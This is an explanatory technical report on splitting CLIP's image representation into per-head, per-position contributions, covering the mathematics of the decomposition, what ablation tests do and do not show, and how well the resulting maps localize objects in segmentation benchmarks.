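# Splitting CLIP's image representation by attention head and image position to separate object, context and background, and what is lost when indirect effects are ignored

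## How does CLIP compare an image with a text?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), introduced by OpenAI in 2021, is a neural network that scores how well an image matches a text. Its image encoder and text encoder each turn their input into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The score is high when the two vectors point in nearly the same direction.

The score is a single number for the whole image, so it does not show which part of the image produced it. A photograph of a duck on a lake may match the word "duck" because of the duck, the lake, or both. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) showed in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* that when the image encoder is a vision transformer, a common type, the image vector is a sum of many small terms, most of which belong to a particular part of the network and a particular place in the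 image. Interpreting those terms correctly requires knowing how CLIP is built and what "effect" means inside a network.

### Training and the CLIP score

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying text. They first tried to train a network to predict the words of each caption, but it learned slowly. They then gave it the easier task of matching the images in a batch to their captions. This contrastive training was about four times as efficient in their comparison as predicting the words.

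A training step uses N = 32,768 image-text pairs. The encoders produce N image vectors and N text vectors in the same space, the joint image-text space, and the training program compares every image with every text. The measure of comparison is the cosine similarity, here called the CLIP score. For an image I with vector v and a text T with vector t,

S(I, T) = ⟨v, t⟩ / (‖v‖ ‖t‖)

where ⟨v, t⟩ is the inner product (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results) and ‖v‖ is the length of v. The score lies between −1 and 1. For each image, a softmax turns its N scores into probabilities:

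p(i) = exp(S(i, i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(S(i, j)/τ)

Here S(i, j) is the score of image i with text j, and p(i) is the probability the network assigns to the correct caption for image i. The loss is −log p(i), averaged over the batch, and a matching term does the same for each text across all the images. The temperature τ controls how sharply the probabilities depend on differences in score. It started at 0.07 and was learned during training.

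Under this loss, only differences between scores carry meaning, because adding the same amount to every score would leave all the probabilities unchanged. In practice, even good matches score far below 1. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) reports averages of roughly 13 to 19 for photographs paired with the names of parts such as "tail", evidently with the cosine multiplied by 100. The loss also does not refer to regions of the image. Anything in a picture that helps to pick its caption out of 32,768 candidates lowers the loss, whether or not the caption names it.

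CLIP can sort images into categories without further training, which is known as zero-shot classification. The user writes one sentence per category, such as "A photo of a crane.", computes a text vector for each, and assigns the image to the category with the highest score. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, Radford and colleagues raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points by using this sentence template instead of the bare class name, and by another 3.5 by averaging the text vectors of 80 templates. Their best model reached 76.2% accuracy without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images.

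The text vector stays fixed while we study an image, so the score is a linear function of the image vector, apart from division by the image vector's length. If the image vector is a sum of pieces, the score is the sum of the pieces' inner products with the text vector, divided by that length.

### From pixels to the image vector

OpenAI trained CLIP with two kinds of image encoder. The decomposition concerns one of them, the vision transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues adapted from language transformers in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). The numbers below are for ViT-L/14, one of the larger CLIP encoders.

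The encoder first cuts a 224 × 224 pixel image into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, which gives a 16 × 16 grid of 256 patches. A learned linear map turns the 588 colour values of each patch into a vector of 1,024 numbers. The encoder then adds a position embedding to each vector. This is a learned vector that marks the patch's place in the grid, which the network would otherwise have no information about.

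The encoder then adds one extra vector, the class token, to the front of the sequence. It starts out identical for every image and corresponds to no part of the picture. Its final state becomes the image vector, so all information specific to the picture has to reach it from the patches inside the encoder. The sequence now has 257 positions, numbered 0 to 256, with the class token at position 0.

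These vectors pass through 24 layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and then an MLP block (a multilayer perceptron, here a small two-layer network), which works on each position separately. Neither block overwrites the vectors it receives. Each adds its output to them. If Z(l) stands for all the vectors after layer l, the two updates are

Ẑ(l) = Z(l−1) + Attention(LN(Z(l−1)))

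Z(l) = Ẑ(l) + MLP(LN(Ẑ(l)))

with separate learned weights in every layer. LN is layer normalization: it takes the vector at one position, subtracts the mean of its entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift to each entry.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum at each position the residual stream. They studied language models, but the structure is the same. Each block takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, and that output stays there unless a later block cancels it.

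An attention block consists of several heads working in parallel, 16 of them in ViT-L/14. Each head multiplies the normalized vector at every position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value, each with 64 entries. To update the class token, the head computes the inner product of the class token's query with the key of every position, divides by the square root of 64, and applies a softmax. This gives each position a positive attention weight, and the weights add up to 1. The head then averages the values using these weights, and an output matrix maps the average back to 1,024 numbers for the residual stream.

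Queries and keys thus determine which positions a head takes information from, while the value and output matrices determine what it passes on. Attention is usually described as joining the results of all heads end to end and multiplying them by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is the same as multiplying each head's result by its own slice of the matrix and adding up the products. Each head's output is itself a sum over the positions it draws on.

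Through attention, the vector at a position also soon contains information from other patches. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far across the image heads attend in their own vision transformers. In the early layers, some heads attended to nearby positions while others already attended to much of the image. In the second half of the network, most heads attended widely. This report therefore uses "patch" for a square of the input image and "position" for the slot in the sequence that began as that patch.

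After the last layer, the encoder applies one more layer normalization to the class token and multiplies it by a projection matrix P, which takes the 1,024 numbers to the 768 dimensions of the joint space:

image vector = P · LN(final class token)

### Direct, indirect and total effect

An attention head in layer 21, for example, can change the image vector in two ways. What it adds to the class token stays in the residual stream until the end, and it also changes the input to the blocks in layers 22 to 24, which may then add something different.

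A very small network is enough to separate the two. Its residual stream is a line running from left to right. Block A adds its output to the line first, then block B reads the line and adds its own output. The total at the right-hand end is the score. B partly cancels A, adding −2 when A adds 3, and 0 when A adds 0. When A adds 3, the score is therefore 3 − 2 = 1. There are three ways to remove A by setting its output to 0.

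| Intervention | Term from A | Term from B | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | −2 | 1 | |
| Total effect: remove A and recompute B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Direct effect: remove A, hold B as it was | 0 | −2 | −2 | −3 |
| Indirect effect: keep A, but compute B as if A were gone | 3 | 0 | 3 | +2 |

The terms "direct effect" and "indirect effect" come from the study of causation. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) uses the example of a drug that gives patients headaches. They take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may itself affect the disease. The drug's direct effect is the effect it has when each patient takes only as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. Its indirect effect is the effect of withholding the drug but giving each patient the amount of aspirin they would have taken with it. We can't observe the same patient both with and without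 the drug at once, but we can run a neural network twice on the same input and set any value by hand. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) applied the definitions to transformers in this way.

In the table, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect, −3 + 2 = −1, because the score is the sum of what A and B wrote. Pearl showed that direct and indirect effects need not add up in nonlinear systems. In CLIP, the final layer normalization and the division by the vector's length both depend on the whole image vector, so the effects add up exactly only if those scale factors are frozen at their values from the original run.

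A component can have a large direct effect but no total effect. If B cancelled A completely, removing A would not change the final result, although A's direct effect would still be −3. McGrath and colleagues describe another case with the same result, in which B contributes nothing while A is intact and adds the missing 3 when A is removed.

In CLIP, a block can directly affect the image vector only through what it writes into the class token. If an MLP block in layer 10 changes the vector at a patch position, that change has no direct effect, and it can affect the image vector only if a later attention head carries it to the class token. An analysis restricted to direct effects therefore counts the contribution of that head and the position it reads from, but omits what earlier blocks contributed to the vector at that position.

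### Mean-ablation

A was easy to remove from the small network because 0 plainly meant "nothing", but real components have no such value. Ablation means removing a component to see what happens, and *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that something always has to be put in the component's place. Zero is the simplest choice, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect a network to treat zero as neutral. A component may write a large constant vector for every input, and later layers will have adapted to it.

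Mean-ablation replaces a component's output with its average output over a dataset, often computed separately for each position. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) uses 20,000 samples to compute this average for language models. Resample ablation, a common alternative, inserts the output that the component produced for some other input.

According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), mean-ablation deletes the information that varies across the dataset and preserves what is constant. If every image showed a bird, a component's average output would still contain whatever it writes for birds in general, so the ablation would remove only what distinguishes one bird picture from another.

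The procedure can measure either a total or a direct effect. Replacing a head's output while the network runs, and letting all later layers respond, gives the total effect. Gandelsman and colleagues measure only the direct effect. They leave the run unchanged and, in the sum that makes up the image vector, replace only the component's own term with its average over ImageNet's validation images. The direct effect is the resulting drop in zero-shot accuracy.

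### Object, context and background

The terms "object", "context" and "background" refer to parts of the image. If a photograph shows a dog on a lawn and the text is "tail", the object is the area that shows the tail. The context is whatever else in the image suggests a tail, mainly the rest of the dog, including its head, since dogs usually have tails. The background is the lawn behind the dog.

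When the text is "dog", the object is the whole animal, including its head and tail, and the lawn is context to the extent that it suggests a dog. The boundary between object and context depends on the text, while the background stays the same. A method that separates an animal from its surroundings may therefore not help when the text names one of the animal's parts.

Kazmierczak and colleagues separate object from context with segmentation masks, which mark the pixels that show the named thing. Locations that overlap the mask belong to the object, and all others belong to the context. They study concept bottleneck models, which score an image for a list of named concepts and then classify it from those scores alone. If such a model gives "tail" a high score for a dog whose tail is out of view, its explanation cites something not in the picture. They call this concept hallucination.

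The same problem arises with backgrounds, where it is easier to test. Waterbirds, a dataset from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), combines photographs of birds with pictures of water or land, so a duck can appear in front of a forest. When CLIP gives a bird on a water background a high score for "waterbird", the score alone does not show whether CLIP is responding to the bird or to the water.

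## How is the image vector split across layers, heads and positions?

Every block of the encoder adds its output to the residual stream, and every attention head averages over positions, so the image vector is a sum. Elhage and colleagues worked out the algebra in 2021 for small language models, mostly without MLP blocks. Gandelsman and colleagues applied it to CLIP, where one can also compare each term of the sum with a text, because each term is a vector in the joint image-text space.

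### Unrolling the residual stream

Only the final state of the class token enters the image vector, so it is enough to follow position 0. Let z₀(l) be the class token after layer l, a(l) the vector that the attention block of layer l adds to it, and m(l) the vector that the MLP block adds. The last layer of ViT-L/14 then computes

z₀(24) = z₀(23) + a(24) + m(24)

In the same way, z₀(23) equals z₀(22) + a(23) + m(23), and so on down to the start. Substituting each equation into the one before it gives

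z₀(24) = z₀(0) + Σₗ a(l) + Σₗ m(l)

where l runs from 1 to 24. This is exact. The projection matrix P is linear, so projecting the sum is the same as projecting each term and adding up the results. If we leave the final layer normalization aside for now, the image vector is a sum of 49 vectors in the joint space: one from the initial class token, 24 from attention blocks and 24 from MLP blocks.

The blocks produced these vectors for one particular image. The sum includes a(24), for example, but does not show how the earlier layers shaped it.

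### Splitting attention by head and position

The attention terms divide further. Let α(i,l,h) be the attention weight that the class token gives to position i in head h of layer l, and let zᵢ(l−1) be the vector at that position when it enters the layer. W(l,h) is the product of the head's value and output matrices, a single matrix of 1,024 × 1,024 numbers. The output of the attention block at the class token is then

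a(l) = Σₕ Σᵢ α(i,l,h) · W(l,h) · LN(zᵢ(l−1))

where h runs over the 16 heads and i over the positions 0 to 256. The weights α differ from image to image. W(l,h) is the same for all images, and because a head's values have only 64 entries, it can write in at most 64 independent directions.

Projecting one summand into the joint space gives the contribution of position i through head h of layer l:

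c(i,l,h) = P · α(i,l,h) · W(l,h) · LN(zᵢ(l−1))

ViT-L/14 has 24 × 16 × 257 = 98,688 of these contributions for every image. What remains is the projected initial class token and the projected MLP outputs. Kazmierczak and colleagues collect them in a single remainder, here called r:

v = Σ c(i,l,h) + r

The formula treats each attention weight as fixed, although the softmax makes the weights depend on one another. If a head gives an object patch a weight of 0.6 and that patch is removed, the softmax redistributes the 0.6 among the other positions. Their contributions would then change even if their own vectors stayed the same. A contribution therefore measures a patch's share of the actual result, but does not predict the result without that patch.

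The vector zᵢ(l−1) is itself a sum of everything that earlier blocks added at position i, and one could substitute that sum too. Elhage and colleagues do so in small attention-only models, where each term of the expanded sum follows one path from input to output. In ViT-L/14, the paths through exactly two heads in different layers involve 70,656 pairs of heads, even before splitting by position. Paths through MLP blocks cannot be separated, because an MLP applies a nonlinear function to its whole input. Gandelsman and colleagues do not make this second substitution, so each contribution describes only the final transfer of information into the class token.

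### From contributions to parts of the score

Inserting the sum for v into the formula for the CLIP score gives

S(I, T) = [ Σ ⟨c(i,l,h), t⟩ + ⟨r, t⟩ ] / (‖v‖ ‖t‖)

so each contribution accounts for a definite amount of the score. The amount can be negative, when a head writes something that points away from the text. For one head, the 257 values ⟨c(i,l,h), t⟩ form its contribution map A(l,h). Apart from the value for the class token, they can be laid out on the 16 × 16 grid of patches and viewed as a picture.

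Adding over some of the indices answers coarser questions. The sum over positions is the head contribution, the whole of what one head writes:

c_head(l,h) = Σᵢ c(i,l,h)

*Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* uses such sums to audit the 384 heads of a ViT-L/14, and the sum over layers and heads gives the position contribution, the whole of what the class token received from one position:

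c_position(i) = Σₗ Σₕ c(i,l,h)

One can also sum over the heads of a single layer. *TraceCLIP* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) does this to get one vector per patch, and uses these vectors to divide images into labelled regions.

To see what each sum keeps, suppose an image has two patches, one showing the object and one the background, and the encoder has two heads. Assume also that the class token's attention to itself adds nothing and that all values are already divided by the two lengths.

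| | Object patch | Background patch | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Head 2 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Both heads | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Remainder | | | 0.01 |
| CLIP score | | | 0.25 |

The contributions sum to 0.12 for each head, and to 0.13 for the object and 0.11 for the background. Only the four separate values show that head 1 draws mostly on the object and head 2 mostly on the background.

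A large share of a score can be irrelevant to a classification, which depends only on differences between scores. Suppose a second text scores 0.22 on the same image, and head 2 also contributes 0.09 to that score from the background patch. This contribution makes up more than a third of the first score but none of the 0.03 difference between the two scores. To explain a choice between two texts, one has to divide each text vector by its length, subtract one from the other, and take the inner products with the result.

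### What is exact and what is chosen

The steps so far are exact for a given image, but they left out the final layer normalization. For the final class token z, with μ the mean of its entries and σ their standard deviation, this operation is

LN(z) = (γ/σ) ∗ z + (β − μγ/σ)

where γ and β are the learned scale and shift, and ∗ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. (The formula omits a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.) The normalization thus multiplies z by a scale and adds a constant part. Gandelsman and colleagues record μ and σ while the network runs. They absorb the scale γ/σ into P and divide the constant part equally among all the contributions c(i,l,h). The terms then add up to the actual image vector again.

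Dividing the constant part equally is a convention. Every position has 384 contributions, so the convention shifts every position's total equally and leaves their order unchanged. It does affect totals for regions, because regions with more positions receive more of the constant part. If the constant part accounts for −0.05 of a score, an object that covers 20 positions receives about −0.004 of it, while the other 236 patches receive about −0.046.

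Other ways of dividing the image vector would be just as exact. Elhage and colleagues point out that subtracting the mean is a linear operation. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so one could subtract each term's own mean from it, leaving only β to distribute. The individual contributions would differ but still add up to the same image vector.

The scale is harder to handle because σ depends on the whole class token. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* explains that when one component writes a larger vector, the normalization shrinks every other component's share, and that removing a component enlarges the rest. The decomposition ignores this by keeping σ at its recorded value.

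*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) measured the error from using such a fixed scale in a GPT-2 language model. For each attention head, it compared the fixed-scale estimate of the head's effect on the output with the change in output after subtracting the head's vector from the final stream and normalizing again. On average, the two differed by 49% of the typical size of the effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%).

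That figure does not apply directly to CLIP, whose score also divides by the length of the image vector, ‖v‖. A change in σ rescales nearly the whole image vector, and the division cancels most of that change. But ‖v‖ also depends on all the terms together, so dividing by it causes the same problem. For example, if the image vector is the sum of A = (3, 0) and B = (0, 4), and the text vector is t = (1, 0), then the image vector (3, 4) has length 5 and the score is 3/5 = 0.6. The decomposition assigns all of this score to A and none to B, but without B the image vector would be (3, 0) and the score would rise to 1.

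The decomposition can also make the opposite error and credit a term whose removal would not change the score. For example, a term that points in the same direction as the image vector and is a fifth as long receives a fifth of the score, but removing it leaves the vector's direction, and therefore the score, unchanged. *READ* (2026) raises this objection for video models that also normalize before their output. Such a decomposition reproduces the output exactly, but it credits tokens that only rescale the stream and to which the output is not sensitive. In those models, 32 to 44% of the readout direction was responsible for such credit.

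The problem is much smaller in zero-shot classification. Every category's score is divided by the same image vector length, so the length doesn't affect which category scores highest.

The layer normalization at the input of each block needs no such treatment, because it affects what the block computes and the decomposition starts from the block's output. It must still appear in the formula for c(i,l,h), because the head takes the normalized vector as input.

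In every head, the class token can attend to itself at position 0, which gives the contributions c(0,l,h). By the late layers the class token has already collected information from all over the picture, so these contributions have no place on a map of the image. Gandelsman and colleagues leave them out of their maps because they have little effect on accuracy in the test described next. Liu and colleagues keep only the positions from 1 upwards from the start. In both cases the values on the map add up to less or more than the full score, and the difference is the class token's own contribution plus the remainder.

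### Which terms matter for classification?

To find out which terms they could neglect, Gandelsman and colleagues used mean-ablation on three models from OpenCLIP, an open-source reproduction of CLIP. The table gives the percentage zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet after they replaced the direct contributions named in each column heading with their means.

| Model | Nothing replaced | All MLP terms | Class token's attention to itself | Both |
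|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 70.22 | 67.04 | 69.37 | 67.32 |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.25 | 74.12 | 74.38 | 73.87 |
| ViT-H/14 | 77.95 | 76.30 | 76.89 | 76.29 |

In ViT-L/14, replacing all 24 MLP terms lowered accuracy by 1.13 percentage points, and replacing the class token's attention to itself lowered it by 0.87. The MLP replacement hurt the smallest model most, lowering its accuracy by 3.18 points. That model also did slightly better with both replacements than with the MLP replacement alone, so differences of a few tenths of a point probably aren't meaningful.

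For the attention blocks, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the terms of all layers up to a certain depth, then raised that depth. Accuracy hardly changed until they reached the last four layers, then fell steeply. In ViT-L/14 these are layers 21 to 24, which the paper numbers 20 to 23 because it counts from zero. These four layers contain 64 of the 384 heads. The rest of the paper, including the TEXTSPAN procedure, deals only with these heads. TEXTSPAN describes each head's output with short texts.

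These results justify neglecting the other terms when studying how CLIP tells ImageNet's categories apart, but they don't show that those terms are small. Mean-ablation preserves whatever is constant across images, so ablating a block that wrote the same large vector for every image would not reduce accuracy. The initial class token is identical for every image, and *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) describes the direct effects of the MLPs as nearly constant. The remainder in the score of a single image with a single text may therefore be much larger than the 0.01 in the example above, and anyone who reports what share of a score comes from the object should calculate it.

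The tests also leave the forward pass unchanged, so the heads in the last four layers still receive what every earlier block added at the patch positions. Without that earlier processing, a patch position would give the late heads little beyond the colours of one small square. The tests therefore don't show that CLIP could do without its MLP blocks or its first 20 attention blocks. In the 2024 paper, for example, averaging out what the neurons of a single MLP layer contribute through later attention heads lowered the accuracy of a ViT-B/32 to 29.6%.

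### Other vision transformers

The derivation requires that blocks only add to the residual stream, that the output is linear in that stream once the normalization scale is fixed, and that a text encoder shares the output's space. CLIP's vision transformers meet all three conditions. Many other image encoders are not paired with a text encoder, and some of them also merge neighbouring positions between blocks, restrict attention to small windows, or average over all positions at the end instead of using a class token.

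Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, avoid a separate derivation for each design by automating it. When a network runs, the software can keep a graph of all the operations that led to the output. Their algorithm, RepDecompose, walks through this graph backwards from the output:

- At an addition, it decomposes both inputs and keeps the two lists of terms.
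- At any other linear operation, it decomposes the input and applies the operation to each term.
- Where attention adds up the values from different positions, it keeps the summands apart.
- Where attention joins the results of its heads end to end, it fills up each result with zeros to the full length, which turns the joined vector into a sum with one term per head.
- At a nonlinear operation, it stops and returns what it has found as a single term.

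The algorithm also stops at the input of each attention or MLP block, because continuing would add terms for the influence of one block through another, and the number of terms would quickly become unmanageable. Like the original method, it therefore yields only direct contributions. Both methods also have to choose, somewhat arbitrarily, how to distribute constants. Balasubramanian and colleagues divide the mean in each layer normalization, and the fixed bias vectors in the linear maps, equally among all the terms present at that step, so the MLP terms receive a share. Gandelsman and colleagues distribute the constant part among the attention contributions alone.

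Balasubramanian and colleagues train a linear map for each component that carries its contributions into CLIP's joint space, where they can be compared with texts. Training adjusts the maps so that an image's mapped contributions add up to a vector pointing in nearly the same direction as CLIP's own vector for that image. A penalty keeps each map close to orthogonal, meaning close to a rotation or reflection. An orthogonal map preserves lengths, so a feature that dominates a component before the mapping still dominates it afterwards.

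They checked the maps on DeiT, a vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet. DeiT's classification layer has a vector for each category, so they could list the ten categories that best describe each component without using CLIP. They then made a second list using the learned maps. On average, 18.5% of the categories matched exactly, compared with 15.5% without the penalty and 8% when all components shared a single map. Some of the remaining categories were near misses, but text labels obtained this way are clearly less certain than in CLIP, where contributions need no mapping.

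The extension also shows that the last few layers do not dominate in all vision transformers. Balasubramanian and colleagues replaced the direct contributions of whole layers with their averages, starting with the last layer and working backwards. In CLIP and in DINOv2, a model trained on images without captions or labels, ImageNet accuracy fell to zero once they had replaced the last few layers. In four models trained on ImageNet (DeiT, DINO, Swin and MaxViT), accuracy declined gradually and reached zero only after they had replaced more than half of the layers. Replacing MaxViT's last four layers barely reduced its accuracy. They suggest that models trained on ImageNet store the features useful for its categories redundantly across layers.

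For CLIP, this experiment complements the one by Gandelsman and colleagues, which began with the first layer. The late layers' direct contributions are almost enough for classification, and the early layers' direct contributions are useless without them. An analysis of MaxViT limited to four layers would miss most of what matters, so Balasubramanian and colleagues decompose 20 of its layers. They leave its convolutional blocks whole, so those blocks' contributions are not split by position.

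### CLIP with a ResNet encoder

The other kind of image encoder OpenAI trained for CLIP is a ResNet, a convolutional network. Its blocks also add their output to their input, but a ReLU then replaces any negative numbers in the sum with zero, which prevents the unrolling. If the stream holds 3 and a block adds −2, the ReLU receives 1 and returns 1. Applied to 3 and −2 separately, it would return 3 and 0, which add up to 3. There is no unique way to divide the actual result of 1 between the stream and the block, and the same problem arises after every block.

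Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, therefore decompose only what comes after the last ReLU. At that point the encoder has a grid of locations, with one activation per neuron at each location. A single attention layer then combines the locations into the image vector. Since no further blocks follow, the whole image vector is a sum over this layer's heads and positions, with no remainder of MLP terms.

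Bu and Gandelsman split each term once more. A head's combined value and output matrix has one row for every neuron, so the contribution of neuron n at location i through head h is

r(i,n,h) = α(i,h) · zᵢ(n) · w(n,h)

where zᵢ(n) is the neuron's activation at that location and w(n,h) is the row that belongs to it. They tested these terms, summed over locations, on a CLIP ResNet with 70.7% accuracy on ImageNet. They kept the most influential 20% of the neuron-head pairs and replaced the others with their averages, which lowered accuracy by only about 5%. Each pair also writes along what is practically a single direction in the joint space. Reducing every pair to one direction left accuracy at 70.7%, while doing the same to whole neurons, added up over all heads, reduced it to 66.9%.

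The class token is less of a problem in this encoder than in a vision transformer because it starts as the plain average of all the locations. Apart from its position embedding, one could divide its contribution among them exactly. The decomposition shows which location the last layer took information from, but it cannot separate out the information that the many convolutions in earlier blocks had brought there from other parts of the picture.

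## How well do the position contributions match the object in the picture?

The decomposition gives every position a share of the CLIP score. In a photograph of a dog, one would expect positions on the dog to have the largest shares of the score for the text "dog". Researchers test this by turning the shares into an outline of the object and comparing it with one drawn by people.

### Turning a position map into a segmentation

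Gandelsman and colleagues start from a text such as "An image of a dog" and take the inner product of its vector t with each position contribution. This gives a position map with one value per patch:

m(i) = ⟨c_position(i), t⟩

A position can have a high value for every text, which reveals nothing about dogs. They therefore also compute a map for every ImageNet class description and subtract the average of these maps. Because the inner product is linear, this is the same as subtracting the average class text vector t̄ from t:

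m′(i) = ⟨c_position(i), t − t̄⟩

The corrected map shows which positions favour "dog" over the average category. This suits classification, which depends only on differences between scores, but its values no longer add up to a share of the score for "dog" itself.

The last step is a threshold. The protocol comes from *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020): enlarge the map to the size of the image and count every pixel above the map's mean as object. Three measures then compare the result with the human outline:

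- Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels that the map assigns correctly to object or background.
- Intersection over union (IoU) divides the area that the two outlines share by the area that at least one of them covers. The mean, mIoU, averages this over object and background.
- Mean average precision (mAP) needs no threshold. It ranks the pixels by their map value and is high when the object's pixels come first.

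Suppose an object covers 64 of 256 patches, and the map marks 80 patches, 48 of them on the object. The pixel accuracy is 81%. The IoU is 50% for the object and 77% for the background, so the mIoU is 63%. Moderate scores are less impressive than they seem, because a map that marked nothing would still get a pixel accuracy of 75% and an mIoU of 37.5%.

### The 2023 result and later tests

Gandelsman and colleagues tested their position maps on ImageNet-segmentation, a set of 4,276 ImageNet photographs with outlined objects. The maps reached an mIoU of 54.50, against 47.47 for the best earlier method they compared, from Chefer and colleagues. Their pixel accuracy was 75.21% and their mAP was 81.61.

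Other methods have since scored higher than the position map. *ConceptAttention* (2025), which extracts maps from an image generator instead of CLIP, reached an mIoU of 71.04 on the same photographs. It also tested the position map on PASCAL VOC, another set of outlined photographs. The position map scored 56.24 on images with one category of object. On images with several, where each patch had to be assigned to one category, it scored 38.10 and ConceptAttention scored 51.39.

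The mIoU also depends heavily on the threshold. *LeGrad* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2024) tested the position map of a ViT-B/16 with a fixed threshold of 0.5 and reported an mIoU of only 40.26. The mAP, which uses no threshold, was 81.4, almost the same as in the original test. Most of the drop in mIoU therefore probably comes from the threshold rather than the map itself.

Another reason for caution is that most images in ImageNet-segmentation show a single object near the centre, so a map can score well by favouring the centre. *READ* included a control map in its tests on videos that always highlighted the middle of the frame. This map achieved substantial localization scores without using the video, the model or the category.

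### Contributions compared with patch states

In TraceCLIP, Liu and colleagues tested position contributions on COCO, which has images of everyday scenes with boxes around the objects. For each layer, they summed each patch's contributions over the heads and compared the result with two other vectors that CLIP provides for that patch. One is the final patch state, the vector at the patch's position after the last layer, normalized and projected as if it were the class token. The other is the patch's value vector in the last attention block, merged across heads and projected.

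They ran three probes:

- Region accuracy: average the vectors of all patches inside an object's box and check whether the nearest category text is the right one.
- Pointing accuracy: find the patch that responds most strongly to the object's name and check whether it lies inside the box.
- Inside–outside gap: subtract the average response outside the box from the average response inside it.

The results for ViT-L/14 were:

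| Vector for each patch | Region accuracy (%) | Pointing accuracy (%) | Inside–outside gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final patch state | 8.7 | 14.0 | −0.048 |
| Last-layer value | 7.4 | 26.4 | 0.005 |
| Contribution, layer 21 | 35.8 | 60.8 | 0.188 |
| Contribution, layer 22 | 32.9 | 60.9 | 0.180 |
| Contribution, layer 23 | 42.8 | 64.9 | 0.257 |
| Contribution, layer 24 | 47.1 | 68.9 | 0.287 |

The negative gap in the first row means that final patch states respond more strongly to an object's name outside the object than on it. Contributions from all four layers do far better, and those from the last layer do best. The scores mostly improve from layer to layer, but region accuracy and the gap both dip in layer 22. In the smaller ViT-B/16, all three measures rise with every layer but start much lower, with a region accuracy of only 7.9% for contributions from the fourth-to-last layer. The position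 map adds up several layers, so it mixes contributions of unequal quality.

### Why final patch states localize badly

CLIP's loss doesn't train the final patch states to match a text, because the encoder discards them and the loss doesn't depend on what the last block writes at the patch positions. The patch states entering layer 24 do affect the image vector, but only through that layer's heads. The heads' value and output matrices convert these states into directions that the final projection P can map to the joint space. Applying P directly to a patch state skips this conversion, which is included in a position's contribution.

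Liu and colleagues' analysis of the last block fits this account. They read out the vectors at the patch positions at successive stages of the block. In ViT-L/14, region accuracy was 0.9% for the block's input and 37.9% for the output of its attention heads, which use the same value and output matrices at every position. Adding that output to the residual stream reduced accuracy to 9.9%, and the MLP reduced it only slightly further, to 8.7%. Accuracy was still 8.7% when they replaced the MLP's output at every position with its average over the image. The loss of accuracy thus comes from the older content of the stream, which outweighs what the attention heads have just added.

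Lan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ClearCLIP*, had found the same pattern in a ViT-B/16. They segmented COCO-Stuff, a version of COCO with labels for every pixel, and got an mIoU of 4.4 from the sum of stream and attention output, 11.6 from the attention output alone, and 0.01 from the stream alone. In the stream, the same few vector entries are extremely large at nearly every position, so all the vectors point in similar directions and cosine similarity barely distinguishes them. Zhou, Jiang and Zhu (2025), in *Improving Visual Discriminability of CLIP for Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation*, measured how well the similarity of two patch vectors predicts whether the patches show the same category. In ViT-L/14 the prediction became much worse over the last seven layers they examined, while the match with text improved only slightly.

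The translation into the joint space cannot be the whole explanation, because the last-layer values also pass through it and differ from the contributions only in lacking the attention weights. These weights scale each head's part of a contribution by how strongly the class token attends to that position, whereas a plain value vector counts all heads equally. Liu and colleagues conclude that this weighting selects the content that CLIP's training has aligned with text.

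### Using contributions to segment images

Contributions alone still make a rough segmentation, because each patch gets its label without regard to its neighbours. TraceCLIP therefore uses them only as a guide. It gives every patch a provisional label, the category text with the highest response, and a confidence p between 0 and 1. It then treats the patches as a grid on which each step between neighbours has a cost:

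cost = 1 if the labels agree, and 1 + min(p(i), p(j)) if they differ

Crossing a confident boundary between two objects therefore adds a lot to a path's length, and the distance between two patches is the length of the shortest path between them. TraceCLIP then replaces each patch's value vector with a weighted average over all patches, giving the most weight to patches that are close and also have similar queries in the last layer. Finally, it projects the averages into the joint space and compares them with the category texts.

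With ViT-B/16, TraceCLIP reached an average mIoU of 39.8 on five datasets without a background category, against 38.2 for NACLIP, the best earlier method compared. On three datasets with a background category, it scored 42.7 against 41.4. The gains were larger with ViT-L/14, at 39.0 against 34.5 and 38.4 against 35.5 respectively, but that comparison leaves out NACLIP. It also leaves out the method of Zhou and colleagues and *ResCLIP* (2024), which had already improved on NACLIP. None of these methods requires further training, so their omission leaves TraceCLIP's lead over its strongest competitors uncertain.

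In separate tests of each part with ViT-B/16, on the five datasets without a background category, final patch states scored 11.9 and last-layer contributions scored 25.6. Averaging the values over patches with similar queries scored 37.5 without using contributions. Guidance from the contributions added the last 2.3 points.

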